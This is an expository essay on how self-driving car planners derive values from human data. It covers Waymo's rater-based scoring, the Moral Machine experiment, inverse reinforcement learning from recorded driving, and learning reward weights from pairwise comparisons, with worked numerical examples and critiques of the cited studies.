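Waymo's WOD-E2E uses real recordings and trained raters. Xu and colleagues describe how a labeller first watches a whole 20-second clip to understand the critical event, then picks the moment when it requires a decision, such as to slow down or give way. Under the instructions, this should be the earliest moment when the event is visible, but the car should also have already started to respond. The options that people rate may therefore start from a position that the car's response has already affected.

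A prediction model generates up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds. Software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes and keeps a varied selection, usually fewer than 12. The labeller picks three of these. At least one must be good driving, while the other two should show different and possibly worse decisions. Raters can play the clip forward to see how each trajectory fits with what other road users did next. This makes conflicts easier to spot, but it gives raters hindsight that no driver has. It also assumes that those road users would have done the same whatever the car did.

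Each trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. The deductions add up, and raters can take off more when a trajectory has several faults. The best of the three trajectories never scored below 6, which Waymo treats as the minimum for safe and feasible driving.

The deductions work like the weights in a cost function, and Waymo set them before anyone rated a clip. Breaking the law loses 2 points, the same as a safety fault and twice as much as needless braking. Suppose a rater applied this scheme to the car behind the cyclist, with the opposite lane empty. Following would score 10, or 9 if the rater thought it inefficient. Crossing the solid line would score 8 where the law forbids it, and squeezing past would also score 8 because it is a safety fault. The invented planner penalised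 squeezing past five times as heavily as crossing, and the experts whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed consistently put safety before the law. A rater who agreed with those experts would have no obvious way to show it, because the extra deductions apply only to combinations of faults. Raters still decide what counts as a fault, but their scores partly reflect Waymo's priorities.

### Scoring a new plan against the ratings

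A planner's trajectory will rarely match any of the three rated ones exactly, so Waymo needed a rule for scoring the trajectories in between. Its rater feedback score compares the planned position with each rated trajectory at three and five seconds:

score = s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

Here s is the human rating, and m is the distance between the two positions divided by a tolerance. This ratio is calculated separately for distance along the road and distance sideways, and m is the larger of the two. A plan within the tolerance gets the full rating. Beyond it, the score drops steeply, to a tenth of the rating at twice the tolerance. The planner's final score is its best across the three rated trajectories, averaged over the two times, with a minimum of 4.

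At speeds of 11 m/s or more, the tolerance is 1 m sideways and 4 m along the road at three seconds, rising to 1.8 m and 7.2 m at five seconds. It shrinks at lower speeds, reaching half these values below 1.4 m/s.

These tolerances are large compared with the distances that matter to a cyclist. Suppose raters give 10 to a trajectory that starts at 6 m/s and passes the cyclist with a gap of 1.5 m. A planner proposes the same pass with a gap of 0.7 m, which is 0.8 m off. The sideways tolerance at that speed is 0.74 m at three seconds and 1.33 m at five, so the plan scores 8.3 and 10 at those times, for an average of 9.1. It would get at least 9.1 even if the raters had also seen the closer pass and given it a 4, because the formula keeps the best match. The score can show whether a planner made the right kind of decision, such as passing or waiting, but it is a poor measure of how much clearance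 people want.

Another problem is that a plan resembling none of the rated trajectories gets the minimum score of 4, whether it is a sensible option that nobody rated or a serious mistake. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a model turned right where every rated trajectory turned left, and it still got a 4.

The score does measure something that distance from the recorded path misses. Across 19 submissions to Waymo's public leaderboard, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between the two measures. One method, WayNet, was among the closest to the recorded paths but had a lower rater feedback score than most, while another, HMVLM, showed the opposite pattern. This would be expected if a scene usually allows several good trajectories and the recording contains only one. But 19 submissions is a small sample, and the six methods the paper describes in detail all scored within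 a narrow range, from 7.54 to 7.99.

Xu and colleagues also checked that the score rises with changes that engineers expect to improve a model. It rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they trained a model on the new dataset, gave it more cameras and let it sample several plans. A more convincing test would be to have raters judge the models' plans directly and compare their ratings with the formula's scores.

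### The Moral Machine

The best-known judgments about self-driving cars concern crashes that the car cannot avoid. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used a website to collect 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Users saw a car that would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. They were asked "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicked on one of the two outcomes. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and sex, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

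The team measured the importance of each factor by how much it changed the probability that users would spare a character, averaged over everything else in the scene. This probability was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, though less strongly. Preferences varied by region. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries and much stronger in a group of Latin American countries and some countries with French influence.

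Even a judgment shared by millions of people does not settle what a car should do. German ethical guidelines from 2017 prohibit distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the three strongest. Awad and colleagues argue that policymakers should be ready for a backlash when a car kills a child, but not that they should give way to public opinion. Their respondents were volunteers who had found the website, and they warn against treating the results as definitive evidence of what societies want.

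Critics object that the scenarios hardly ever occur. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) calls the combination of circumstances they require "vanishingly unlikely" and notes that such collisions never appear in the news or in court decisions. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* argues that the scenarios are too contrived to inform engineering or policy. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) argues that people who use dilemmas to validate a machine's decisions misunderstand what philosophers designed them for.

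Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how rare these situations are, because drivers who die in a crash can't report that they faced a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one. They argue that society should agree in advance on how to handle such cases, however rare they are. They add that cars will more often face situations where harm is merely possible, and will then have to divide the risk among the people on the road.

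This reasonably answers the objection about rarity, but another objection seems more damaging for anyone designing a planner. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* points out that a car makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, whereas the Moral Machine assumes certainty about who everyone is and who will die. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this certainty is "technologically unrealistic" and say they needed it to keep the project manageable. As a result, the experiment's 39.61 million decisions don't show how people want to divide risk, including how many seconds of delay a small reduction in the risk to a cyclist is worth.

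In *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*, Anthony and De Freitas (2019) suggest a more practical use of ethics, in which developers may teach cars to prioritise detecting and avoiding vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, over objects like parked cars.

### How the question changes the answer

The Moral Machine forced people to choose a victim. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested what happens when they don't have to. It asked 2,352 people in the US and the UK how companies should program self-driving cars. On the question of gender, one group had to choose between killing men to save women and killing women to save men, and 87.7% chose to save women. The other group could also say that cars should treat men and women equally, and 97.9% did.

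In their published reply, Awad and colleagues object that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, which made the third more attractive. They argue that "indiscriminately kill" men and women would have described it just as accurately. In a second study, Bigman and Gray used a more neutral third option, which was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, although 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

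The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data collected without this wording. After making their choices in the dilemmas, 585,531 users set sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. They still favoured the young, but most often chose equality between men and women. Their choices in the dilemmas favoured high-status people, but their sliders favoured treating people equally regardless of status. The sliders may have understated the differences from users' earlier choices, since each one started at an estimate based on those choices.

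The status result is the most instructive one for a developer, because a model fitted to people's choices between crashes would have learned a bias that the same people reject when asked directly. This could happen with ordinary driving too. If annotators tended to prefer videos in which the car gave less room to shabby-looking cyclists, a model could learn that preference even though few of the annotators would defend it.

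### Judging everyday traffic

*NCSU researchers ditch 'trolley problem' to help autonomous vehicles make moral decisions* (James, 2023) describes a North Carolina State University study designed to examine moral judgment without dilemmas. The study has seven everyday scenarios, each with eight versions that vary the driver's character, whether the driver obeys a traffic rule and how the trip ends. In one scenario, a caring or abusive parent is late for school and either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat the red. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor crash. Participants rate the driver's behaviour from 1 to 10.

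In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) gave 274 philosophers written versions of two scenarios. Good character, obeying the rule and a good outcome each raised their ratings. The philosophers' preferred moral theories made no detectable difference to how much weight they gave each factor.

In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) then presented slightly adapted versions of the same stories to 457 ethicists. About half read the stories and the rest watched them as computer-generated videos. The table gives the average effect of each factor on the rating.

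| Factor | Effect in text | Effect in video |
|---|---|---|
| Good rather than bad character | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| Obeying rather than breaking the rule | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| No collision rather than a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 (not significant) |

People who watched the videos rated rule-breakers lower, as one would expect, but people who read the stories rated them higher. Averaged over both formats, obeying the rule appeared to make no difference. The result for readers contradicts the 2025 study, which used very similar text. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that readers may have imagined circumstances that excused the violation, or seen it as trivial, but their design cannot distinguish these explanations. However, they cite an earlier study of life-and-death dilemmas that found no significant difference between text, ordinary video and virtual reality.

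A developer who used these ratings directly would give the law a positive weight if people had watched videos and a negative one if they had read text. Character had the largest overall effect, but it is also hard to use because a planner cannot be a caring or abusive parent. Cecchini and colleagues argue that a car's driving style can play a similar role, since harsh braking or pushing into gaps may look like bad character. This is plausible, but their participants judged human drivers.

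### Judging from the passenger seat

Helou and colleagues acknowledge that annotators find it difficult to judge speed and comfort from a simulation. Annotators do seem to notice large differences in speed, since 33 of 34 preferred a car that passed a pedestrian closer but much more slowly. But they cannot feel sudden braking in a video as a passenger would, so a cost function fitted to their comparisons would probably put too little weight on comfort.

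Basu and colleagues' simulated rides were closer to a passenger's experience. One ride was in the participant's own driving style. To stop people from recognising it, the team changed the scenery, shuffled the order of the manoeuvres and smoothed out quirks of the steering. They measured defensiveness by features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns.

Overall, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), but preferences varied between participants and tasks. Nine of the 15 participants preferred a different style from their own on at least one of the four driving tasks. The difference in defensiveness was significant on only two tasks. On another, which involved changing lanes around a slowing car and merging back, the average preferred style was more aggressive than the participants' own. One participant, who did not know the driving was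 their own, remarked that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably". On each task, between 46% and 67% of participants failed to identify their own style.

The p-value is probably too low, because the test treated about 60 ratings from 15 people as independent. Participants could also choose only among four styles, so the study does not show what they would have liked best. The main finding still matters for data collection, because if people can't recognise their own driving, asking them to demonstrate or describe the style they want may not work. Letting them experience several styles, ideally in a real car, and choose one seems more promising.

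Even then, what people approve of can differ from what they want for themselves. In six online studies, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*) found that participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred for themselves cars that would protect their passengers at all costs. Asking what a car should do can therefore produce the opposite ranking from asking which car someone would ride in, so a developer has to decide which question to ask.

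Raters also bear none of the consequences of their choices. They don't arrive late if they prefer the video of the car waiting behind the cyclist, or risk hitting anyone if they prefer the close pass. Choices with real consequences would be better evidence. In 2020, Awad and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet record consumers' actual choices. Self-driving cars now operate in some US cities, so companies can start to observe these choices. However, a passenger who picks one service over another may care more about the price and the wait than about how the car passes cyclists.

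Recordings of human drivers capture decisions with real consequences, but those consequences fall unevenly on road users. A driver who squeezes past a cyclist saves time, while the cyclist bears most of the danger. A developer who wants to know how much clearance is enough should therefore also ask cyclists, preferably about passes they have experienced while riding.

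## Inferring a reward function from recorded driving

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that best explains what drivers did. If drivers always chose the option with the highest reward, every recorded decision would strictly limit the possible weights in that function. But when two drivers in the same scene choose differently, no single set of weights makes both choices the best. Most methods therefore assume that drivers choose with some randomness and that options with lower rewards are less likely to be chosen.

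### From choices to weights

The noisy-choice model, also called the Boltzmann model, makes this assumption precise. The probability that a driver chooses trajectory τ is

P(τ) = exp(−cost(τ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over all the available trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra unit of cost divides an option's odds by about 2.7. In the invented example, the original weights gave costs of 1.2 for following the cyclist, 0.8 for crossing the line and 4.0 for squeezing past. The model therefore predicts that drivers will choose these options with probabilities of 0.39, 0.58 and 0.02.

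Many other formulas could reproduce the average clearance, line crossing and delay in a set of recordings. This one has the highest entropy, meaning it spreads probability as evenly as those averages allow, so it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond them. Ziebart and colleagues introduced the method based on it, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in 2008.

Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. The logarithm of the probability of one recorded choice is

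log P(τ) = −cost(τ) − log Z

Slightly raising the weight on a feature lowers the first term in proportion to how much of that feature the recorded trajectory has. It also raises the second term in proportion to the average amount the model predicts. Averaged over all the recordings, the slope for each weight is

slope = (model's average of the feature) − (recorded average of the feature)

Training changes each weight by a multiple of its slope, recalculates the predictions and repeats. If drivers cause less delay than the model predicts, the weight on delay rises. When the predicted averages match the drivers' averages, the slopes are zero and training stops.

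Suppose that out of 100 recorded drivers, 20 follow, 50 cross and 30 squeeze past. If training adds the full slope to each weight, the first update looks like this:

| | Clearance shortfall | Line crossing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's average | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Recorded average | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Change in weight | −0.22 | +0.08 | +0.23 |
| New weight | 4.78 | 0.88 | 1.23 |

The model predicted that 2 drivers in 100 would squeeze past a cyclist, but 30 did, so the update lowers the weight on clearance. In effect, the learned reward function now gives less weight to cyclists' safety. The method does not treat close passes as mistakes, and further updates lower the weight again.

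### Why behaviour does not fix the reward

The final weights have to reproduce the split of 20, 50 and 30. Dividing one option's probability by another's removes Z and leaves two equations:

line − 1.2 × delay = ln(20/50) = −0.92

0.8 × clearance − line = ln(50/30) = 0.51

There are three unknown weights, so infinitely many sets fit. The table shows three of them and what each implies about the drivers' trade-offs.

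| Clearance weight | Line weight | Delay weight | 10 cm less clearance is as bad as | Crossing the line is as bad as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.8 s of delay | 0 s of delay |
| 1.64 | 0.8 | 1.43 | 1.1 s | 5.6 s |
| 3.11 | 1.98 | 2.41 | 1.3 s | 8.2 s |

In the first row, drivers don't mind crossing a solid line at all, while in the third they would wait eight seconds to avoid it. All three rows predict the same behaviour in this scene, because moving from one row to another adds the same amount to every option's total penalty.

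Training that starts from the original weights ends at those in the third row, because plain updates of this kind lead to the nearest set that fits. The line weight more than doubles, although it's impossible to tell from the recordings whether drivers care about the line. A developer looking only at the final weights could mistake this effect of the starting point for respect for the law.

The recordings still narrow the range of possible weights. Unless people like crossing solid lines, every set of weights that fits the recordings makes 10 cm of clearance worth between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds of delay, compared with five seconds under the original weights. These drivers will clearly give up clearance to save a little time, however much they dislike crossing the line.

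The remaining uncertainty affects predictions for other roads. If the line were dashed and crossing it were legal, the three rows would give predicted crossing rates of 50%, 69% and 88%. Recording drivers on such a road would add a third equation and identify the right row. Recording another thousand drivers in the original scene would make the shares more precise but would not add an equation.

Without varied scenes, developers have to rely on assumptions. They commonly assume that weights are small, and so penalise the sum of the squared weights. In this example, a very light penalty would produce a line weight of −0.44, as if drivers liked crossing solid lines. Also ruling out negative weights would produce the first row. Neither result comes from evidence about the line, so it would be better to base the assumption on something like a survey of drivers.

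The overall size of the weights is also ambiguous. Multiplying the original weights by ten did not change the choice of a planner that always picks the option with the highest reward, but in the noisy-choice model it raises the share of drivers who cross from 58% to 98%. Small fitted weights can therefore mean either that drivers care little about the features or that they choose erratically.

A more practical problem arises when a van in the opposite lane rules out crossing. The noisy-choice model then divides the drivers who would have crossed between following and squeezing past in the existing ratio of 20 to 30, so it predicts that 60% of drivers squeeze past. But drivers who cross may do so to give the cyclist room, and would wait if they couldn't. In that case only 30% would squeeze past. A planner that chose the option with the lowest fitted cost would squeeze past every time, although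 only a minority of the recorded drivers did, because every set of costs that fits the data gives squeezing past a lower cost than following.

### Learning the weights of individual drivers

Part of that problem comes from fitting one cost function to drivers with different preferences. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) compared separate reward functions for individual drivers with a single shared one. The data covered fifteen minutes of morning traffic on a 640 m stretch of US Highway 101 and came from NGSIM, the older American dataset known for its measurement errors.

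A driver can choose among infinitely many trajectories, so nobody can calculate Z exactly. Huang and colleagues approximated it with about 30 candidates for each scene. Each candidate combined a target speed within 5 m/s of the current speed with a decision to stay in the lane or move left or right. A smooth curve connected the car's current state to the target speed and lane over five seconds.

The features covered speed, acceleration, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), closeness to the vehicles in front and behind, collisions, and how much other vehicles would have to brake. To estimate this braking, the team simulated the other vehicles. They followed their recorded paths until the candidate trajectory got in their way, then slowed down according to a standard car-following formula.

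The team set the collision weight by hand at −10, a large penalty, instead of learning it from the recordings, because this made the model more accurate. One likely reason is that drivers hardly ever crash, so recordings can show that people avoid collisions but not how much delay they would accept to avoid one.

The team tested 100 drivers. To measure accuracy, it took the model's three most probable trajectories and calculated how far the closest one was from the driver's actual position after five seconds.

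| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Separate reward for each driver | 2.07 m |
| One reward for all drivers | 2.68 m |
| Standard formulas for following and lane changing | 4.50 m |
| Constant speed | 4.99 m |

The learned rewards clearly did better than the simpler models, but the comparison favoured the learned rewards because it allowed them three predictions and each simpler model only one.

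The advantage of individual rewards is also less certain than it looks in the table. Each driver was in view for 50 to 70 seconds, which the team divided into 50 five-second windows, so the windows must overlap heavily. The team randomly picked 35 for training and 15 for testing, so each individual model was tested on windows that partly repeated its own training data, while the shared model was trained on only 20 vehicles. When the team replaced the recorded movements of surrounding traffic with forecasts, as a real car would have to, the errors became 2.32 m for the individual models and 2.72 m for the shared one, and the gap shrank from 0.61 m to 0.40 m.

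Individual drivers' rewards are easy to interpret. One driver in the study gave speed more weight than comfort, and the model predicted a nearly 75% chance that this driver would overtake on the right. Another cared mainly about comfort, and the model predicted an 88% chance that this driver would stay in lane even though the left lane was faster. But it is hard to tell from a minute of driving on one road whether a driver has a lasting preference or is just in a hurry. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of constant weights may not hold elsewhere. They also note that their reward might not work for training a policy from scratch, since they used it only to rank ready-made candidates.

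Accurate predictions also don't show that the weights are right. The three rows in the cyclist example are equally accurate in the recorded scene, and their predictions differ only on a different road. Ludlow, Lyu and Dolan (2024) similarly argue in *Hierarchical Learned Risk-Aware Planning Framework for Human Driving Modeling* that methods of this kind perform reasonably in familiar situations but generalise poorly to new ones.

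### Drivers who misjudge risk

The noisy-choice model allows for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. Cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed, describes several of these. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. A common formula for the second effect replaces a probability p with

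w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, people don't distort probabilities. *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2019) estimated γ at 0.67 from drivers entering a roundabout, who had to decide whether to pull in ahead of an approaching car without knowing if it would give way. At that value, people treat a 1% chance as if it were about 4%, and a 90% chance as about 76%.

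When preferences are inferred from driving, a distorted probability can look like a strong preference. Suppose a bend hides part of the opposite lane, so that crossing the line carries a 1% chance of meeting a van, with a penalty of 30. The expected penalty of 0.3 plus the line penalty of 0.8 is 1.1, less than the 1.2 for following, so a driver who knew the odds would cross. A driver who treats the 1% as 4% would wait. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the driver knows the odds, so it would infer a line weight of at least 0.9 from the wait. A model that includes the distortion could keep the line weight at 0.8, and the planner could then combine the driver's weights with more accurate probabilities.

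Sun and colleagues separated the reward weights from the distortion by fitting them in stages. They first used inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights on speed, acceleration, jerk and safety from stretches of driving that did not involve the decision to enter. They then held these weights fixed and fitted the distortion to the decisions to enter.

The model predicted 95% of decisions correctly, while a simple rule based on which car would arrive first managed 82%. A neural network scored 97% when frames from the same encounter could appear in both the training and test sets, but only 65% when they could not. This suggests that a structured model can learn from far less data than a neural network. The dataset contained just 67 encounters at one entrance, and the team did not test its own model with γ set to 1, so the study shows that a model with distorted probabilities can predict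 these drivers well, but not that the distortion makes it accurate.

### Courtesy to other road users

Drivers also respond to how their actions affect others. When Huang and colleagues removed the feature for braking by other vehicles, the error of their shared model rose from 2.68 m to 3.41 m. The error of the individual models rose only from 2.07 m to 2.20 m.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, developed a more detailed measure of courtesy. It compares two forecasts of what another car will do, one with the driver present and one without. The smaller the difference, the more courteous the driver's action. The full reward combines courtesy with self-interest and confidence. Self-interest covers the driver's own progress, comfort and safety, while confidence favours actions that make the other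 car's response easier to predict.

The method estimates the relative weights of these terms while a person is driving. It starts with many possible combinations of weights and favours those that make the observed movements likely. The team applied it to cars entering three roundabouts and calculated the share of time each term dominated.

| Roundabout | Sign at entrance | Pairs of cars | Self-interest | Courtesy | Confidence |
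|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First US site | Stop | 168 | 27% | 49% | 23% |
| Second US site | Yield | 25 | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| German site | Yield | 26 | 35% | 14% | 51% |

At the two sites with yield signs, courtesy dominated 31.0% of the time in the US and 14.4% in Germany, a difference Wang and colleagues attribute to culture. This is weak evidence about the two countries, because it comes from about 25 encounters at a single place in each, and the two American roundabouts differed from each other by slightly more. Roundabout layout, visibility or traffic could explain much of the variation.

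The measure also conflates courtesy with obeying traffic rules. A driver who halts at a stop sign does not disrupt the other driver's plans and so appears courteous, even if they stopped only because of the sign. This probably explains some of the high figure at the first American site.

A bigger problem for the cyclist example is that the measure captures only changes in the other road user's movement. If a driver passes with a gap of 0.7 m and the cyclist rides straight on, the pass counts as courteous, even if it frightened the cyclist. For a model to learn consideration for cyclists, a developer would have to include a feature for the danger or discomfort that a pass causes.

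Courtesy terms help predict behaviour. For entering cars at the first American site, estimating each driver's balance between courtesy and self-interest reduced the prediction error over one second by about 19% compared with assuming pure self-interest. For cars already in the roundabout, which had priority, the improvement was only about 3%.

### When a habit is not a value

The main objection to inferring values from recorded driving is that people often drive in ways they would not defend. They speed, pass cyclists too closely and roll through stop signs. Better data and more accurate models don't solve this problem, because a model that reproduced the recorded driving perfectly would have learned these habits too.

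Some driving habits are discriminatory. UT Austin's *Unyielding Bias* describes a study in which researchers filmed two junctions and coded thousands of encounters between drivers and pedestrians. Drivers were less likely to yield to people who appeared to be male, homeless, or Black or brown. These groups were also more likely to cross against the signal or away from the crossing, which may account for part of the difference.

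The effect of such a bias on a learned reward depends on the features. A cost function that contains only clearance, line crossing and delay cannot respond to skin colour. Fitting it to these drivers would average out the bias and make the car slightly less likely to stop for anyone. A neural network that scores trajectories from camera images could learn to respond to appearance directly, and inspecting its weights would not reveal this.

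The motoring press covered this worry in September 2026. AutoSpies' *AI Is Learning Bad Habits From Human Drivers* (2026) carried the opening of an article from the car site CarBuzz, which describes the temptation to keep rolling when a pedestrian steps onto a crossing and suggests that the type of pedestrian might affect the decision. The excerpt cites no study. Eight days later, AutoSpies' *UK Study Claims Autonomous Vehicles Consider Race, Age, Disabilities And Gender* (2026) reproduced the abstract of a King's College London preprint, *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The preprint is probably the source of the first story too.

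Both headlines overstate the study, which tested general-purpose language and image models rather than self-driving cars. Some researchers propose using such models to make driving decisions. To test the language models, Yoldas and colleagues used an image model to describe driving scenes with a pedestrian about to cross, reviewed the text by hand and kept 3,157 descriptions. They then added personal characteristics to the descriptions and checked whether each language model would stop.

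Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped 92% of the time when the description did not mention the pedestrian's gender, but only 61% when the pedestrian was female. It stopped just 10% of the time for a pedestrian described as paralysed. GPT-4o, a much larger model, nearly always stopped, and its few significant differences were as small as half a percentage point.

These results are worrying for anyone who wants to let a small language model drive, but they don't show that the models learned their biases from drivers. The drivers in Texas yielded less to men, whereas Qwen-3 yielded less to women. Qwen-3 also stopped most often when the description left out gender, so it may have been reacting partly to the extra wording. The concern that reward functions fitted to driving records will reproduce drivers' biases therefore rests on how the method works and what drivers do, not on this study.

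### Programmed habits

A car's bad driving habits may be programmed rather than learned from people. In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the US because its Full Self-Driving Beta software could roll through junctions with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla's engineers had programmed this behaviour to occur only under set conditions. For example, the car had to detect no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and the speed limits had to be 30 mph or lower. American drivers commonly do the same, but the law requires a full stop, and Tesla disabled the feature with a software update.

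The case shows that a regulator can reject a driving habit even if it is common and perhaps fairly safe under the right conditions. It also shows an advantage of explicit programming, since Tesla could identify the feature and switch it off. If a reward function had learned the same habit from recordings, there might have been no separate feature to remove. Engineers would have had to change the data or the weights, or add a rule, and then check that the car came to a complete stop.

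Waymo has also deliberately made its cars drive more like humans. *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Wall Street Journal, 2025) quotes a senior director of product management at Waymo, who says the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". A pedestrian told the newspaper that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had passed its front.

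Other faults that look human may be failures of perception. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, reports on Belgian tests in which Tesla's software drove at an average of 44 km/h in 55% of the 30 km/h zones tested and repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on streets where this is illegal. The system also displayed the wrong limit in 90% of the zones, so speeding that looks like impatience may come from misreading the limit, and changing a learned preference for speed might not correct it.

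### Keeping bad habits out

One reply to the objection is to learn only from good drivers. But if a developer deletes the 30 close passes from the cyclist recordings, no remaining driver accepts any loss of clearance, so the data contain no evidence of how people trade clearance against delay. The fit then improves every time the clearance weight rises, and the weight grows without limit unless the developer caps it.

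Developers can also easily filter for the wrong thing. A developer who kept only drivers who obeyed the solid line would discard the 50 who crossed it to pass wide and keep the 20 who waited. The 30 who squeezed past would also remain unless the filter checked passing distance.

The developer can avoid the first problem by selecting drivers by their overall record and keeping everything they do. Suppose 100 drivers with good safety records split 39, 59 and 2. With the line weight held at 0.8, the inferred clearance weight is about 5.2, close to the original 5. The data now determines the trade-off, although the developer still decided whose driving counts as good.

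Another reply is to model drivers' errors separately from their preferences, as Sun and colleagues do for probabilities. The 30 drivers who squeezed past left a gap of 0.7 m, which is 0.8 m short of the desired 1.5 m. With a line weight of 0.8, this implied a clearance weight of 1.64. If they had thought the gap was 1.2 m, only 0.3 m short, the same choices would imply a clearance weight of 4.37. The drivers might care about cyclists almost as much as the original weights assumed, but be poor at judging distances.

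The recordings fit both explanations equally well. To choose between them, a developer needs other evidence, such as an experiment on how accurately drivers estimate passing distances. Without such evidence, a developer who models errors separately can dismiss any unwelcome habit as a mistake.

A third reply, probably the most useful, is to add people's judgments to the driving data. Participants in Basu and colleagues' simulator study preferred a more defensive style than their own, a difference that recordings of their driving would miss. Judgments can also resolve some of the ambiguity in the weights. If people compare crossing a solid line with waiting for various lengths of time, their answers show how much delay they would accept to avoid crossing it, which the original recordings could not show. Fixed safety rules can rule out a pass at 0.7 m whatever the learned weights are, but the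 developer still needs to know how people would weigh the remaining options against each other.

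## Learning a reward function from comparisons

A planner can't use votes directly, so a developer who has collected people's judgments still has to turn them into weights. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It treats the chance that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B as a logistic function of the difference in reward:

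P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward(A) − reward(B))))

If A and B have equal rewards, the chance that a person prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. The noisy-choice model for recorded driving reduces to this formula when there are only two options, so a developer can fit one reward function to driving and another to judgments, using the same features, and compare the results.

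### From votes to weights

Suppose 100 people judge pairs of trajectories from the cyclist scene. Ninety prefer crossing the line to squeezing past, and 60 prefer crossing to following for 12 seconds. Under the model, the difference between two costs equals the logarithm of the ratio of votes:

0.8 × clearance − line = ln(90/10) = 2.20

1.2 × delay − line = ln(60/40) = 0.41

Holding the line weight at 0.8 gives a clearance weight of 3.75 and a delay weight of 1.00. The calculation depends on the size of each majority, so it can't be done with a dataset that records only the winner of each pair. It also fails if all 100 people agree, just as the fit to recorded driving failed without the close passes.

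Under the same assumption about the line, the drivers' recorded choices gave a clearance weight of only 1.64. The size of the weights also depends on how consistently people choose, so it is safer to compare how each group trades clearance against delay. Losing 10 cm of clearance is as bad as 3.7 seconds of delay by the raters' weights, and 1.1 seconds by the drivers'. If a van blocks the opposite lane, a planner with the raters' weights squeezes past the cyclist only if the expected delay from following is more than 30 seconds. With the drivers' weights, the threshold is 9 seconds.

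This gap doesn't depend on the assumed line weight. 10 cm of clearance is worth more than 1.5 seconds under any weights that fit the votes, and less under any weights that fit the driving, as long as nobody likes crossing solid lines.

The higher figure may reflect what people value, and the lower one a lapse. The difference could also arise because raters give up nothing when they vote for the wider pass, because drivers misjudge the gap, or because the two groups are different people. A developer could narrow down the explanations by having the same people drive the scene and later judge it.

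The model also predicts comparisons that nobody has made yet. Raters prefer crossing to squeezing by 9 to 1 and crossing to following by 1.5 to 1, so they should prefer following to squeezing by 6 to 1, or 86 votes to 14. If the actual vote were 60 to 40, a single reward function would describe these raters badly. The developer would then have to look for groups of raters with different priorities, or for something the features leave out.

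### Choosing the next question

Like the driving data, the two votes cannot determine all three weights. Each row of this table fits the votes equally well. The last three columns give the share of people who would prefer crossing the line to following, depending on how long they would otherwise wait.

| Line weight | Clearance weight | Delay weight | 10 cm less clearance is as bad as | 12 s wait | 24 s wait | No wait |
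|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.75 | 0.34 | 8.1 s of delay | 60% | 69% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 3.75 | 1.00 | 3.7 s | 60% | 83% | 31% |
| 1.98 | 5.22 | 1.99 | 2.6 s | 60% | 94% | 12% |

More votes on the 12-second wait would not help distinguish between the rows. But a developer who asks questions, unlike one who collects recordings, can change the scene. For example, the developer could add a red light just ahead so that passing saves no time, a case where the rows differ.

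Active querying automates the search for useful questions. It works in a loop:

1. Assign a probability to every set of weights under consideration.
2. For each possible question, predict the answer under each set.
3. Ask the question that should narrow the distribution most.
4. Multiply each set's probability by the chance it gave to the actual answer, rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, and start again.

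Suppose the three rows start with a probability of one third each, and a rater prefers to follow the cyclist when there is no wait. The probabilities become 24%, 33% and 42%. Ten such answers would raise the last row's probability to 92%.

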